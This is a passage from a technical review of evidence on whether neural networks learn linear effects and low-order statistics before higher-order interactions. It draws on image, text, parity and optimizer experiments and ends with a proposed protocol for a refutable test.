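Later in training, accuracy on the artificial images fell again, often below 10%. Accuracy can fall like this even if the networks haven't forgotten the simple statistics. Suppose a network has learned x₁ + 3x₂x₃, and on real data both terms predict the label. In a clone with independent inputs, x₂x₃ is +1 or −1 at random and outweighs x₁, so accuracy falls to chance. The coefficient of x₁ may not have changed since the network classified the clone correctly.

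The artificial images are also unlike anything in the training data. Random digits with matching means and covariances are easy to recognise, and accuracy on MNIST fell only modestly. Random CIFAR-10 images made the same way look nothing like their classes. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* argues that telling such classes apart requires correlations among more than two pixels. The drop in accuracy could therefore reflect unfamiliar inputs as well as a growing reliance on interactions. The early peaks are harder to explain this way, because unfamiliarity would only lower accuracy.

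### Amplitude before phase

A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. If the statistics of a set of images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. Swapping phases between images therefore changes only the higher-order statistics.

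In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose Fourier phases they had swapped between the two classes. When the network first began to improve, it did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. It then began to do worse on the swapped patches than on the ordinary ones, which means it had started to use phases.

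Neither stage is mainly linear. If every position has the same statistics, all pixels have the same mean, so a linear rule can use only the overall brightness. The experiment therefore supports the claim that networks learn products of pairs before more complex interactions, but it does not test whether they learn linear effects first. The result is also not a form of spectral bias, because the experiment compares the amplitude and phase of waves at any frequency.

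Ricci and colleagues also calculated how much harder phases are to learn. They trained a single neuron by online SGD to separate normally distributed noise from inputs with the same mean and covariance but one altered phase. When the N inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the neuron learns nothing useful if trained for far fewer than N³ steps, but slightly more than N³ steps are enough. For 100 inputs, this is about a million steps. The leap conjecture gives the same power of N for a leap of 4.

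The gap is smaller for real images because their spectrum is uneven, with slow waves much stronger than fast ones. When Ricci and colleagues gave both texture classes the same natural amplitudes, their networks started learning much sooner than when all amplitudes were set to one, although the classes differed only in phase in both cases. They found similar effects with ResNet18 on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

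Their explanation resembles rescaling the inputs in a fixed kernel. If the altered wave is one of the strong ones, its variance amplifies the higher-order signal. They conjecture that the number of steps then falls from about N³ to about N, up to logarithmic factors. Two datasets may therefore have the same order of learning even though the gap is a thousand times smaller in one of them.

### Diffusion models

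A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, and its network is trained to estimate the noise added to an image. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* reports a test of such a network trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, its loss was the same on real images as on a normal clone with the same mean and covariance. After that, its loss was lower on the real images. The experiment gave the same result on photographs of faces.

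This is better evidence for a linear stage than the classification experiments provide. The loss is a squared error, so if the network's output is linear in its input, its average loss depends only on the mean and covariance of the images and is therefore exactly the same on both datasets. For normally distributed images, a linear function is also the best way to estimate the noise. A nonlinear network could have equal losses by coincidence, but this is unlikely to happen at every checkpoint for 1,000 steps.

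The paper also analyses a simplified network with one hidden unit. The inputs look like ordinary noise except in two directions. One has extra variance, and the other has the same variance as the noise but a non-Gaussian distribution. When the inputs have d dimensions, online SGD finds the first direction from roughly d examples but needs at least about d³ to find the second. For d = 100, that is roughly a hundred examples compared with at least about a million.

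The gap disappears if the two signals are correlated, so that an example with a strong signal in one direction tends to have a strong signal in the other. About d examples are then enough to learn both. This resembles the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, where learning one term makes another easier to learn. The proof assumes that training keeps the weight vector at a fixed length. Without this constraint, the network can stay close to its useless initial solution.

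### Word patterns as statistics

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest statistical model of text is the unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context. A bigram model uses the previous token, and an n-gram model uses the previous n − 1 tokens.

N-gram models correspond to parts of the ANOVA formula. A unigram model makes the same prediction everywhere, so it is the constant f₀ and matches the constant stage that Rubruck and colleagues found in image classifiers. A bigram model adds the main effect of the previous token. A trigram model can also include interactions between the previous two tokens. Suppose the log-odds that the next word is "bucket" are −10 in a typical context, −9 if the word two places back is "kick", and −9 if the previous word is "the". Adding the two effects gives −8 for "kick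 the". If the true value is −4, the remaining 4 is an interaction between the two words.

Belrose and colleagues prove that the frequencies of token patterns in text are moments, the same kind of statistic as means and covariances. They code each position in a text as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token that occurs there. The average product of two entries is the probability that the corresponding tokens both occur at their given positions. Every moment of the coded text is therefore the frequency of some pattern of tokens.

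However, exploiting a statistic of a given order requires a simpler function in language modelling than in image classification, because the predicted token is one of the variables in the statistic. The same is true when a diffusion model estimates a clean pixel from other pixels. The table gives the simplest function that can exploit a statistic of each order.

| Task | First order | Second order | Third order |
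|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two classes apart | x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ |
| Predicting x₁ from the other variables | A constant | x₂ | x₂x₃ |

A language model thus learns its first main effects when it moves from unigrams to bigrams. It can learn interactions between earlier tokens only when it moves beyond bigrams, because a bigram includes just one earlier token.

### How language models pass through n-grams

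Belrose and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated random text from unigram and bigram models of Pythia's training data and measured how well each checkpoint predicted it. The loss on unigram text reached its minimum first, followed by the loss on bigram text, both between steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024, as the models began to learn patterns that the random text lacked. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves.

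After that, the losses fell again without a return to simple statistics. The 12-billion-parameter model predicted later tokens in a random sequence better than earlier ones, so it was probably inferring the kind of text from the sequence itself. A language model late in training can therefore do well on a clone by adapting to it, and an experimenter who tested only late checkpoints could mistake this for reliance on bigrams.

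Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used ordinary sentences rather than artificial text. For about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training data, they compared the log-probability each model gave each word with the word's n-gram log-probability. The study covers 1,418 checkpoints of models including Pythia, two sizes of GPT-2, and smaller models of two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

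In all of these models, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As a model's predictions moved closer to the longer patterns, they moved away from the shorter ones. Six runs each of a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, trained on the same text in the same order, gave closely matching predictions, with a correlation of at least 0.93 between any two of these models from step 80 onwards.

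Michaelov and colleagues also used a regression to separate the influence of unigrams from that of 5-grams, with the similarity in meaning between a word and its context as a third predictor. In the first phase, the unigram coefficient rose sharply while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. In the second phase, the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. Both then levelled off. When the unigram coefficient peaked, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, so the early models were close to simple word counting.

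The later peaks are weaker evidence about interactions, because each longer n-gram also includes a more distant word. A model that has learned main effects for the last two words, but no interaction between them, can match trigrams better than bigrams. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the checkpoints with an additive model of the same words. Michaelov and colleagues also fell back on shorter n-grams to estimate the probability of those missing from the training data, which makes neighbouring n-gram models harder to tell apart.

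### Bigrams that remain in the network

A model's correlation with bigrams can fall while the main effect of the previous token stays intact. As with the image clones, that effect may make up a smaller share of the model's output.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for bigram prediction inside the models. They froze the weights and searched for a small subset that reproduces bigram predictions when the other weights are set to zero. They always kept the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, along with some normalization weights. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion parameters, the predictions made with 0.17% of the searched weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.63 for the complete model.

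Across the checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the subnetworks reproduced bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the complete model's predictions were closest to bigrams. By this measure, the model kept learning bigrams after its predictions had begun to move away from them, so the stages overlap. The subnetworks were still present at the end of training, but bigram information had become somewhat less compact. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000.

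The search method may create some of this agreement, since choosing which of 800 million weights to keep is a powerful form of training. Chang and Bergen tested this by randomizing all of a Pythia 1B model's weights except those in the trained token tables. With no limit on the number of weights kept, the search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the fully trained model. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that the model's original training created it.

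Removing the subnetwork made the trained models repeat a single frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence that the models depend on the subnetwork's weights, but those weights may have other functions besides predicting bigrams.

### Text clones with a limited interaction order

The clones in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) separate the order of an interaction from the distance between words. They were built with a transformer whose attention weights, which control how much each position influences another, don't depend on the text. The network squares its values between layers. With one layer, the prediction for a missing word is a sum of separate contributions from the other words, wherever they are. Each further layer doubles the largest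 number of words that can be multiplied together.

They trained such networks with two, four and six layers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then made clones of 620 stories by repeatedly replacing words according to each network's predictions. Finally, they trained an ordinary BERT-type transformer to fill in missing words in the real stories and tested it on the clones.

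| Layers in the network behind the clone | Most context words that can interact | When BERT's loss on the clone levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 8 | about 30,000 steps |
| 6 | 32 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

Rende and colleagues also count the missing word, so they describe the three clones as having interactions up to order 3, 9 and 33. The losses on all the clones were almost the same until about step 6,000. A second dataset, taken from Wikipedia articles, gave a similar result. A small GPT model that predicted the next word did too, and its loss on the low-order clones stopped improving within 500 steps.

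These results support the view that networks learn simple interactions in text before complex ones. They don't show that networks learn main effects before interactions, because even the simplest clone contains interactions between pairs of context words. A clone from a one-layer network would have made it possible to test this.

Rende and colleagues generated artificial sequences of 20 tokens from a distribution with fourth-order structure and trained a three-layer version of their special transformer on them. The loss first plateaued at the level of the best model with only main effects, then at that of the best model with pairwise interactions, and finally reached the level of the full distribution.

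The architecture helps to explain this order. If the inputs are single numbers, a two-layer version computes

Σ bⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼ(Σ aⱼₖxₖ)²,

where the aⱼₖ are the first layer's weights and the bⱼ are the second layer's. The gradient for each aⱼₖ contains a factor that is itself a sum of first-layer weights. If all the weights start at zero, the bⱼ begin to change at once, but the aⱼₖ stay at zero, and the network can learn only linear effects. With small nonzero weights, the products can grow, but they start slowly. An ordinary transformer has no such clean separation between its layers, so the plateaus may not carry over.

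Clones of real text also differ in quality. The two-layer clone of TinyStories contains passages such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". A network's loss on such text might stop falling because the text is partly unpredictable, even if the network is still learning pairwise interactions. Rende and colleagues add that their sampling method may leave traces of the original stories in the clones, which would make the clones more alike than intended.

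Neither the n-gram comparisons nor the text clones separate the effect of interaction order from that of frequency. A three-word pattern can't occur more often than the two-word patterns inside it, so a network that learned frequent patterns first would also tend to learn short ones first. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that the real bias is toward frequent patterns, and that networks learn low-order statistics first because these describe the most frequent patterns in natural data.

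## Experiments that change the data, the optimizer or the architecture

Watching a network train on natural text or images can't show whether it first learns simple patterns or frequent ones. An experimenter has to change something, such as the data, the optimizer or the architecture, and see whether the learning order changes.

If the frequency explanation is right, a network should learn a simple pattern and a complex one at about the same speed when both occur equally often. Biderman and colleagues offer no experiment to test this explanation.

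Many of the experiments that bear on this examined only finished networks, so they can reveal a final preference but not a learning order.

### A linear effect and an interaction of equal use

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, directly compared how a network learns a linear effect and an interaction. They trained a four-layer fully connected network on 32 binary inputs to predict both the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. If the inputs are coded as ±1, the first is a linear effect and the second is a fourth-order interaction. Each label was positive in half of the examples. Each feature determined its own output, so the network couldn't use one in place of the other.

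This experiment measured test accuracy throughout training, so it does show the order in which the network learned. Although the two were equally frequent, the network learned the single input almost at once and the four-input rule much later. It eventually reached perfect accuracy on both.

The frequency explanation can still hold if "pattern" is defined more narrowly as a particular combination of input values. Complex patterns are then rarer even in uniformly random data, because each value of a single bit occurs in half of the examples, while any particular setting of four bits occurs in only one in 16. But AND and XOR of the same two bits depend on the same four combinations, so a network should learn them equally fast under this explanation. Fixed-feature theory instead predicts faster progress on AND, because two thirds of its variance is linear.

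The linear effect also had a head start. Lampinen and colleagues could read its input from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The network only had to adjust its output weights to use that input, whereas it had to learn to compute the four-input rule. The experiment compares order one with order four, so we can't tell from it how much later a network would learn an interaction between two inputs.

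In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that after training, the single input explained over half of the variance of the activity in the last hidden layer, while the four-input rule explained only about 5%, even though both outputs were perfect. Someone who judged progress by hidden activity would wrongly conclude that the network had hardly learned the interaction. The linear effect's share of the activity also kept growing long after the network's accuracy on it had reached 100%, especially while the network was improving on the interaction.

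Lampinen and colleagues then reversed the order by training a network on the four-input rule until it converged before adding the single input. So a network doesn't need to learn a linear effect before an interaction if the two share no inputs, which agrees with the leap theory.

After the reversal, the linear effect still explained more of the finished network's hidden activity than the interaction did, but by a smaller margin. Counting all activity related to any of the 16 combinations of the four inputs closed the gap, and in some cases put the interaction slightly ahead. With simultaneous training, the gap stayed large even by this broader count. Part of the linear effect's advantage in the finished network therefore came from being learned first. The rest arose because a network can encode an interaction in several ways, which spreads it over more directions.

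To test the effect of prevalence, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two single-input features and two parity rules. One feature of each kind was present in 50% of examples and the other in 10%. In the trained networks, the rarer feature of each kind explained less of the variance in hidden activity than the common one. They suggest that common features receive more gradient updates, so the network learns them earlier. That is plausible, but some of the difference comes from the variance of the features themselves. A yes-or-no feature with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%. Even if both features shifted the hidden activity by the same amount, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance, so the result is weak evidence about learning order.

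Their image experiments give another reason not to infer the order of learning from a finished network. They trained plain convolutional networks and ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, to identify the colour, texture and shape of objects. Both types learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. After training, colour dominated the last convolutional features in the plain networks, but shape dominated them in the ResNets.

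### When a digit and a photograph predict the same label

When either of two features predicts the label, as in the XOR theorem, learning one can leave little to gain from learning the other.

Shah and colleagues (2020) created a popular test of this kind, which joins a handwritten MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Shah and colleagues found that networks trained with SGD relied heavily on simple features, even when complex ones predicted the label equally well or slightly better.

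In Vasudeva and colleagues' version, the top half of each image is a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half is a car or a truck. The vehicle always matches the label, and the digit matches it 95% of the time. They tested trained ResNet-type networks on images in which the digit matched the label only half of the time. The table gives accuracy for the combination of digit and vehicle on which the network's accuracy was lowest.

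| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Complete collages | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced by a black rectangle | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Complete collages, after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |

For at least one combination of digit and vehicle that indicated different classes, the network trained with SGD almost always chose the digit's class. It also misclassified nearly all images of one kind of vehicle when they had no digit, so its output hardly depended on the photograph.

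The network's hidden layers did contain information about the vehicle in the CIFAR half, but the network had not used it. Refitting only the last layer, on data in which the digit was no longer a useful shortcut, raised the worst accuracy to 71%, where guessing would give 50%.

But some of that information may have been there before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, could read colour, shape and texture from untrained image networks with accuracy well above chance. Without the same measurement before training, we can't tell how much of the 71% the network learned. Hermann and Lampinen also found that when two features predicted the label equally well, the trained network preferred the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. In some cases, an easy but less reliable feature suppressed a harder, more reliable one.

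*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) provides newer evidence that networks can learn the CIFAR photographs. The thesis uses a form of projected gradient descent that runs in rounds and is meant to make networks learn more varied features. Models from late rounds held substantially more information about the photographs in their middle layers than models from early rounds. Because the training method was modified, this result doesn't establish that ordinary SGD would learn the photographs if it ran for longer.

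### Parity rules and the amount of data

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied how learning depends on interaction order and the amount of data. Each input was a string of random bits, and the label was the parity of a hidden half of them. The rule is therefore linear for 2-bit strings, a pairwise interaction for 4-bit strings and an eighth-order interaction for 16-bit strings. The labels are balanced in every case.

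Paren trained a fully connected network and a small transformer, usually for 10,000 steps of 256 examples each, and measured their accuracy at the end. This shows which rules a network can learn in that many steps, but it doesn't give exact half-times. With fresh examples at every step, the transformer learned the 10-bit rule but not the 12-bit one, so its half-time for a sixth-order interaction was probably more than 10,000 steps.

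The fully connected network reliably learned rules for up to 16 bits from 8,000 training examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit rules from 8,000 examples, but did worse with more data. The table shows its results on 18-bit strings, where the rule is a ninth-order interaction. In the last two columns, the number of training steps grows with the dataset, so the network trains on each example about 320 times.

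| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The test accuracies of 54% and 50% after 10,000 steps have different causes. The transformer memorised the labels with 2,400 examples, but with 80,000 it hadn't begun to fit them, and it reached perfect accuracy in a longer run. Training accuracy distinguishes the two cases, so an experimenter should check it before concluding that a network can't learn an interaction. For 8,000 examples, the scaled budget is also 10,000 steps, so the two results come from the same settings and differences of about five percentage points may be noise.

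Frequency does matter in these results. A smaller dataset repeats each example more often, and the transformer fitted it faster even though the rule was equally complex. On 22-bit strings, it reached 90% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000, even after ten times as many steps. Paren also found that training on a tenth of the data for most of the run before switching to all of it helped. But repetition doesn't explain why longer parity rules take longer to learn from the same number of examples.

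Paren concludes that transformers cope better with wrong labels and fully connected networks cope better with complex rules. Architecture alone may not explain this difference, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with a lower learning rate and with dropout, which by itself slows the learning of interactions.

In another experiment, five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. Paren trained both networks on 8,000 examples for 100,000 steps and measured the final accuracy. When the weak features were single inputs, the networks learned strong features of up to 12 bits, which are sixth-order interactions. When the weak features were interactions of two or three inputs, the networks already failed at 10 bits.

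So linear effects interfered with the strong interaction less than weak interactions did. This may be because more complex weak features also added more inputs, 20 or 30 instead of 10. In any case, a feature that is right 60% of the time leaves most of the error unexplained, unlike the nearly perfect shortcut in the XOR theorem.

### When a complex feature is worth its cost

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty and colleagues use a compression account to predict how much data a network needs before it prefers a complex feature. They trained fully connected networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5, and varied the size of the training set. They tested the networks only after training, so the results describe which features they prefer by then.

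In one setup, the digit's shape always matched the label, and its colour matched 75% of the time. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, and those trained on larger datasets relied on shape.

The other setup included an interaction. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so the shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They divided the images equally between two environments, in which red and green had opposite meanings, and marked each image with a pattern of pixels that revealed its environment. Neither the colour nor the pattern predicted the label alone, but together they always did. With enough data, the networks switched from using the shape to using this interaction, even though it would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar patterns.

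Across all the experiments by Marty and colleagues, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which the networks actually switched. The researchers measured each feature's complexity, which the theory requires, by training networks on that feature alone and adding up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. A simple feature is thus one that a network learns from few examples. The correlation is good evidence that we can predict which feature a network will use from how quickly networks learn each one separately, but it doesn't explain why some features take more examples to learn.

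Marty and colleagues also increased the number of patterns per environment, which delayed the switch. They attribute the delay to complexity, since the network has to memorise more patterns. But each pattern also appears less often, which explains the delay equally well. With one pattern per environment, each pattern appears in half of the images, but with 50 it appears in only 1%.

However, using a larger dataset changed which feature the networks preferred, even though the share of images containing each feature stayed the same. Frequency can explain this only if the number of occurrences matters rather than the share.

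### Adam

Most theory about learning order assumes SGD, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Weights with small gradients can therefore move almost as fast as those with large ones.

Training with Adam instead of SGD could narrow the gap between when a network learns linear effects and when it learns interactions. With 100 inputs, the first gradient on a relevant weight is about 1 for a linear effect and 0.1 for an interaction between two inputs. SGD therefore moves the weight for the linear effect ten times as fast, while Adam would move both weights at the same speed if there were no noise.

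Gradient noise restores much of the difference in speed. Suppose both gradients have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The square roots of the average squared gradients are about 1.41 and 1.00. Adam's average steps are then 0.71 and 0.10 times the learning rate, so the weight for the linear effect still moves seven times as fast. Large batches have less noise, so Adam should change the order of learning more with them.

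Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient descent and a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learn different boundaries in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their data, one class forms a cluster on the left of the x₁ axis, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the axis and one below, so the best boundary is bent. After long training, gradient descent produces a straight boundary that depends only on x₁, while the simplified Adam produces a bent one that also depends on x₂. The proof uses noise-free gradients, fixed output weights and a simplified loss.

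The theorem concerns the final network and doesn't involve interactions. The ideal log-odds for these clusters are a linear function of x₁ plus a curved function of x₂, so Adam's "richer" solution adds a curved main effect. In a simulation of this data, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

In another experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to separate images of 0 from images of 1 and 2, with a red patch on the first class and a green patch on the second. When they swapped the colours at test time, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of images and the Adam network on 84%, which the researchers take as evidence that Adam produced a less linear decision boundary.

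The agreement figures add little information beyond the accuracies. If all these figures come from the same test images, the linear model's accuracy must have been between 70% and 71.1%. A network with 86% accuracy must then disagree with it on at least 14.9% of images, and the measured disagreement was 16%. So Adam clearly reduced the network's dependence on the patch, but a network using a different linear rule, based on the digits, could have shown almost the same agreement.

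Their experiment with ±1 inputs is more informative about interactions. The true label was +1 when x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x₈ was at least zero, and −1 otherwise. Linear effects account for only about 9% of this rule's variance. Another input was a shortcut with a correlation strength of 0.9, and the rest of the 50 inputs were irrelevant. SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.6% and Adam 97.9%, at similar training loss.

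Vasudeva and colleagues then refitted the last layer to see which rules the hidden layers could support. The correlation with the true rule was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam, and the correlation with the shortcut was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. This is good evidence that Adam can favour interactions over a linear shortcut. However, the networks were compared at only one level of loss, so the result doesn't show whether the network trained with Adam had also learned the shortcut first.

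Lampinen and colleagues found a large gap between linear effects and parity rules with every optimizer they tried, as long as they didn't use dropout. Their networks needed both features, whereas those of Vasudeva and colleagues could rely on either. The optimizer may therefore matter more when features compete, although the two studies also measured different things.

### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. It splits the gradient of each weight matrix into perpendicular directions and gives all of them about the same strength before taking a step. Weak directions then grow as fast as strong ones.

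*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified Muon on a two-layer linear network with small initial weights. Gradient descent learns the directions one by one, taking a time proportional to 1/s for a direction of strength s. Simplified Muon learns them simultaneously, each in a time proportional to √s. If one direction has strength 4 and another has strength 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one. Simplified Muon takes twice as long on the stronger one, because its weights must grow further. Changing the optimizer therefore reverses the order in which the directions are learned, although all of them are linear effects.

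They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits. Each image also contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so the network could use either the pixel or the handwriting. They tracked accuracy during training on images with the correct pixel, with no pixel, and with another digit's pixel, so the results show the order in which the network learned to use the pixel and the handwriting.

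With SGD, the network learned the handwriting first and began to use the pixel later. Its accuracy was the same with and without the pixel until it had nearly reached its best performance on handwriting alone. With Muon, the two accuracies began to differ earlier, and the trained network relied more on the pixel than on the handwriting.

This is a counterexample to the claim that networks always learn the simplest linear effects first. No feature in the image is simpler than a single pixel that identifies the digit, yet the network trained with SGD learned to use it later. Fixed-feature theory suggests this happens because one pixel contributes much less variance than a whole digit, and networks learn slowly from low-variance inputs. The architecture may also contribute, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere and so can't easily use a pixel's exact position.

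When the pixel was dim, networks trained with SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on handwriting alone than those trained with Muon, but Muon did better once the pixel was bright enough. In this experiment, SGD's stronger simplicity bias protected the network as long as the shortcut was weak, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues present Adam's weaker bias as a protection against shortcuts.

The same experiment is the best evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation. The pixel looked identical in every image of a given digit, while the handwriting varied, so a preference for frequent patterns should have favoured the pixel. Making the pixel brighter changed which optimizer learned the handwriting better, even though it didn't make the pixel more frequent.

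### Learned activation functions

The activation function also affects which functions a network learns easily. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learn the activation from data. It consists of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a new network with the activation held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the points to reduce the network's error on validation data, and the process repeats with new random weights.

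Their results on modular arithmetic show how much the activation can change how quickly a network learns an interaction. In one task, a network with one hidden layer had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 27. If we know only one of the numbers, every answer is still equally likely, so the target is a pure interaction between the two. A network with a learned activation converged about ten times as fast as one with ReLU. The activations learned for such tasks looked like sine waves, which suit a target that repeats. Because the target has no linear effect, the experiment doesn't show whether the activation would change the order in which a network learns linear effects and interactions.

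Lampinen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of tanh or ReLU had little effect on the gap between linear effects and parity rules after training. The gap was larger in deeper networks, and width had little effect. Activations may need to differ much more than tanh and ReLU do to change which functions are easy to learn.

Teney and colleagues also used collages of digits and photographs, this time with ten classes and with both halves predicting the label. A fully connected ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was 10%, the chance level. An activation function optimised for the photographs made the network rely more on them, although the training images were the same, so how often patterns occur in the data can't by itself explain the change.

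The outer loop, however, chose the activation using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so it had information that ordinary training lacks. Teney and colleagues also tracked accuracy on both halves throughout training and found that the shift didn't last. With enough steps, the networks relied mainly on the digits. The preference for the simple feature could therefore have looked weaker early in training than it was in the finished network.

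Teney and colleagues compared the accuracy of trained networks on 16 tabular datasets. ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Accuracy was highest when each input passed through its own learned function before the network combined the inputs. Such a function can create a sharp main effect but not an interaction, although later layers can still build interactions from its output. At least part of the difficulty ReLU networks have with tabular data may therefore come from abrupt effects of single inputs, such as the day of the week, rather than from interactions.

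Their measure of complexity doesn't distinguish the two. It adds up how much the network's output changes along straight lines between training examples. On one table, about electricity, it rose steadily during training for every type of network. But a network that computes 2x₁ scores twice as high as one that computes x₁, so the measure can rise just because the outputs grow, without any new curve or interaction.

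## How to design a test that could refute the claim

Most of the experiments so far could not have refuted the claim that networks learn linear effects first. If a target is mostly linear, or if nobody knows how linear it is, even a network with no bias toward linear effects can look linear early in training. Gorji and colleagues came closest to a fair test, because their targets contained a linear effect and a pairwise interaction with equal coefficients. But they used only ten inputs, and the main theories differ mostly in how the gap between learning the linear effect and learning the interaction changes as the number of inputs grows.

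A fair test also needs a prediction written down before training. Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers describe the behavior of trained models in great detail but rarely predict it beforehand.

### The basic experiment

A suitable target is

y = x₁ + x₂x₃ + noise,

with d independent, fair ±1 inputs, of which d − 3 are irrelevant. It has one term of each kind. Both terms equal +1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half, so both have variance 1, and the label noise obscures them equally. All inputs have the same scale. Any explanation based only on how strong or how common a term is must therefore predict that the network learns both terms at the same speed.

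Let R be the half-time of x₂x₃ divided by the half-time of x₁. If the network learns both terms equally fast, R is 1. Both half-times come from the same run, so anything that slows all learning by the same factor does not change R.

The experimenter should also fix a threshold for R in advance, because with enough runs even R = 1.02 would be statistically distinguishable from 1. A threshold of 1.5 is reasonable, though any choice is partly a judgement. The result supports the claim in that setting if the 95% confidence interval for the median R lies entirely above 1.5, and refutes it if the interval lies entirely below 1.5. If the interval includes 1.5, the experimenter should add more runs.

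1. Build a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, including biases. Subtract the untrained network's output from the current output at every step, so that training starts from zero.
2. Train it by online SGD with squared error and a constant learning rate proportional to 1/d.
3. At each checkpoint, measure the recovery of x₁ and x₂x₃ on 10,000 fresh inputs.
4. Stop when the network has recovered 90% of both terms, or after d times as many steps as it needed to recover half of x₁.
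5. Repeat from the same initial weights, with the same sequence of inputs, for the targets x₂ + x₁x₃ and x₃ + x₁x₂. Keep the middle of the three values of R.
6. Repeat all of this with 50 different sets of initial weights, and compute the median R and its confidence interval.

Step 5 is included because random initial weights can favour one input. Across the three targets, each input carries the linear effect once and belongs to the interacting pair twice. In a fully connected network, this balancing mainly reduces noise. In a transformer or convolutional network, where an input's position can matter, it also reduces a systematic bias.

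The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely we can measure R. If each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the previous one, a measured R of 2 could mean a true R anywhere from 1 to 4. If the checkpoints are 10% apart, the error is at most about 10% in either direction, and about 130 checkpoints cover the first 250,000 steps. The experimenter only needs to save two averages at each checkpoint, not the weights.

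Smoothing the curves can also distort R. Karkada and colleagues recorded when a moving average of the training loss, with a half-life of about 7 steps, fell below 0.1, and found that the amount of smoothing affected the measured times. If smoothing adds 7 steps to each half-time, 10 and 20 become 17 and 27, and R falls from 2 to 1.6. Measuring recovery on a large set of fresh inputs makes smoothing unnecessary.

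Recording when each term reaches 10% and 90% recovery can also help. With a fixed kernel, the ratio of the interaction's time to the linear term's time is the same at every level, because both recovery curves have the same shape. If the ratio is much larger at 10% than at 90%, the interaction started slowly and then caught up, which suggests that the features changed during training.

### How many runs

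Published studies vary widely in how often they repeat a run. Karkada and colleagues averaged their main results over three trials, found very little variation, and used single trials for their other checks. Barak and colleagues used 1,000 runs per setting for their detailed measurements of parity learning and reported medians with bootstrap intervals. These intervals are calculated by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the runs, with repeats allowed, and taking the median of each sample.

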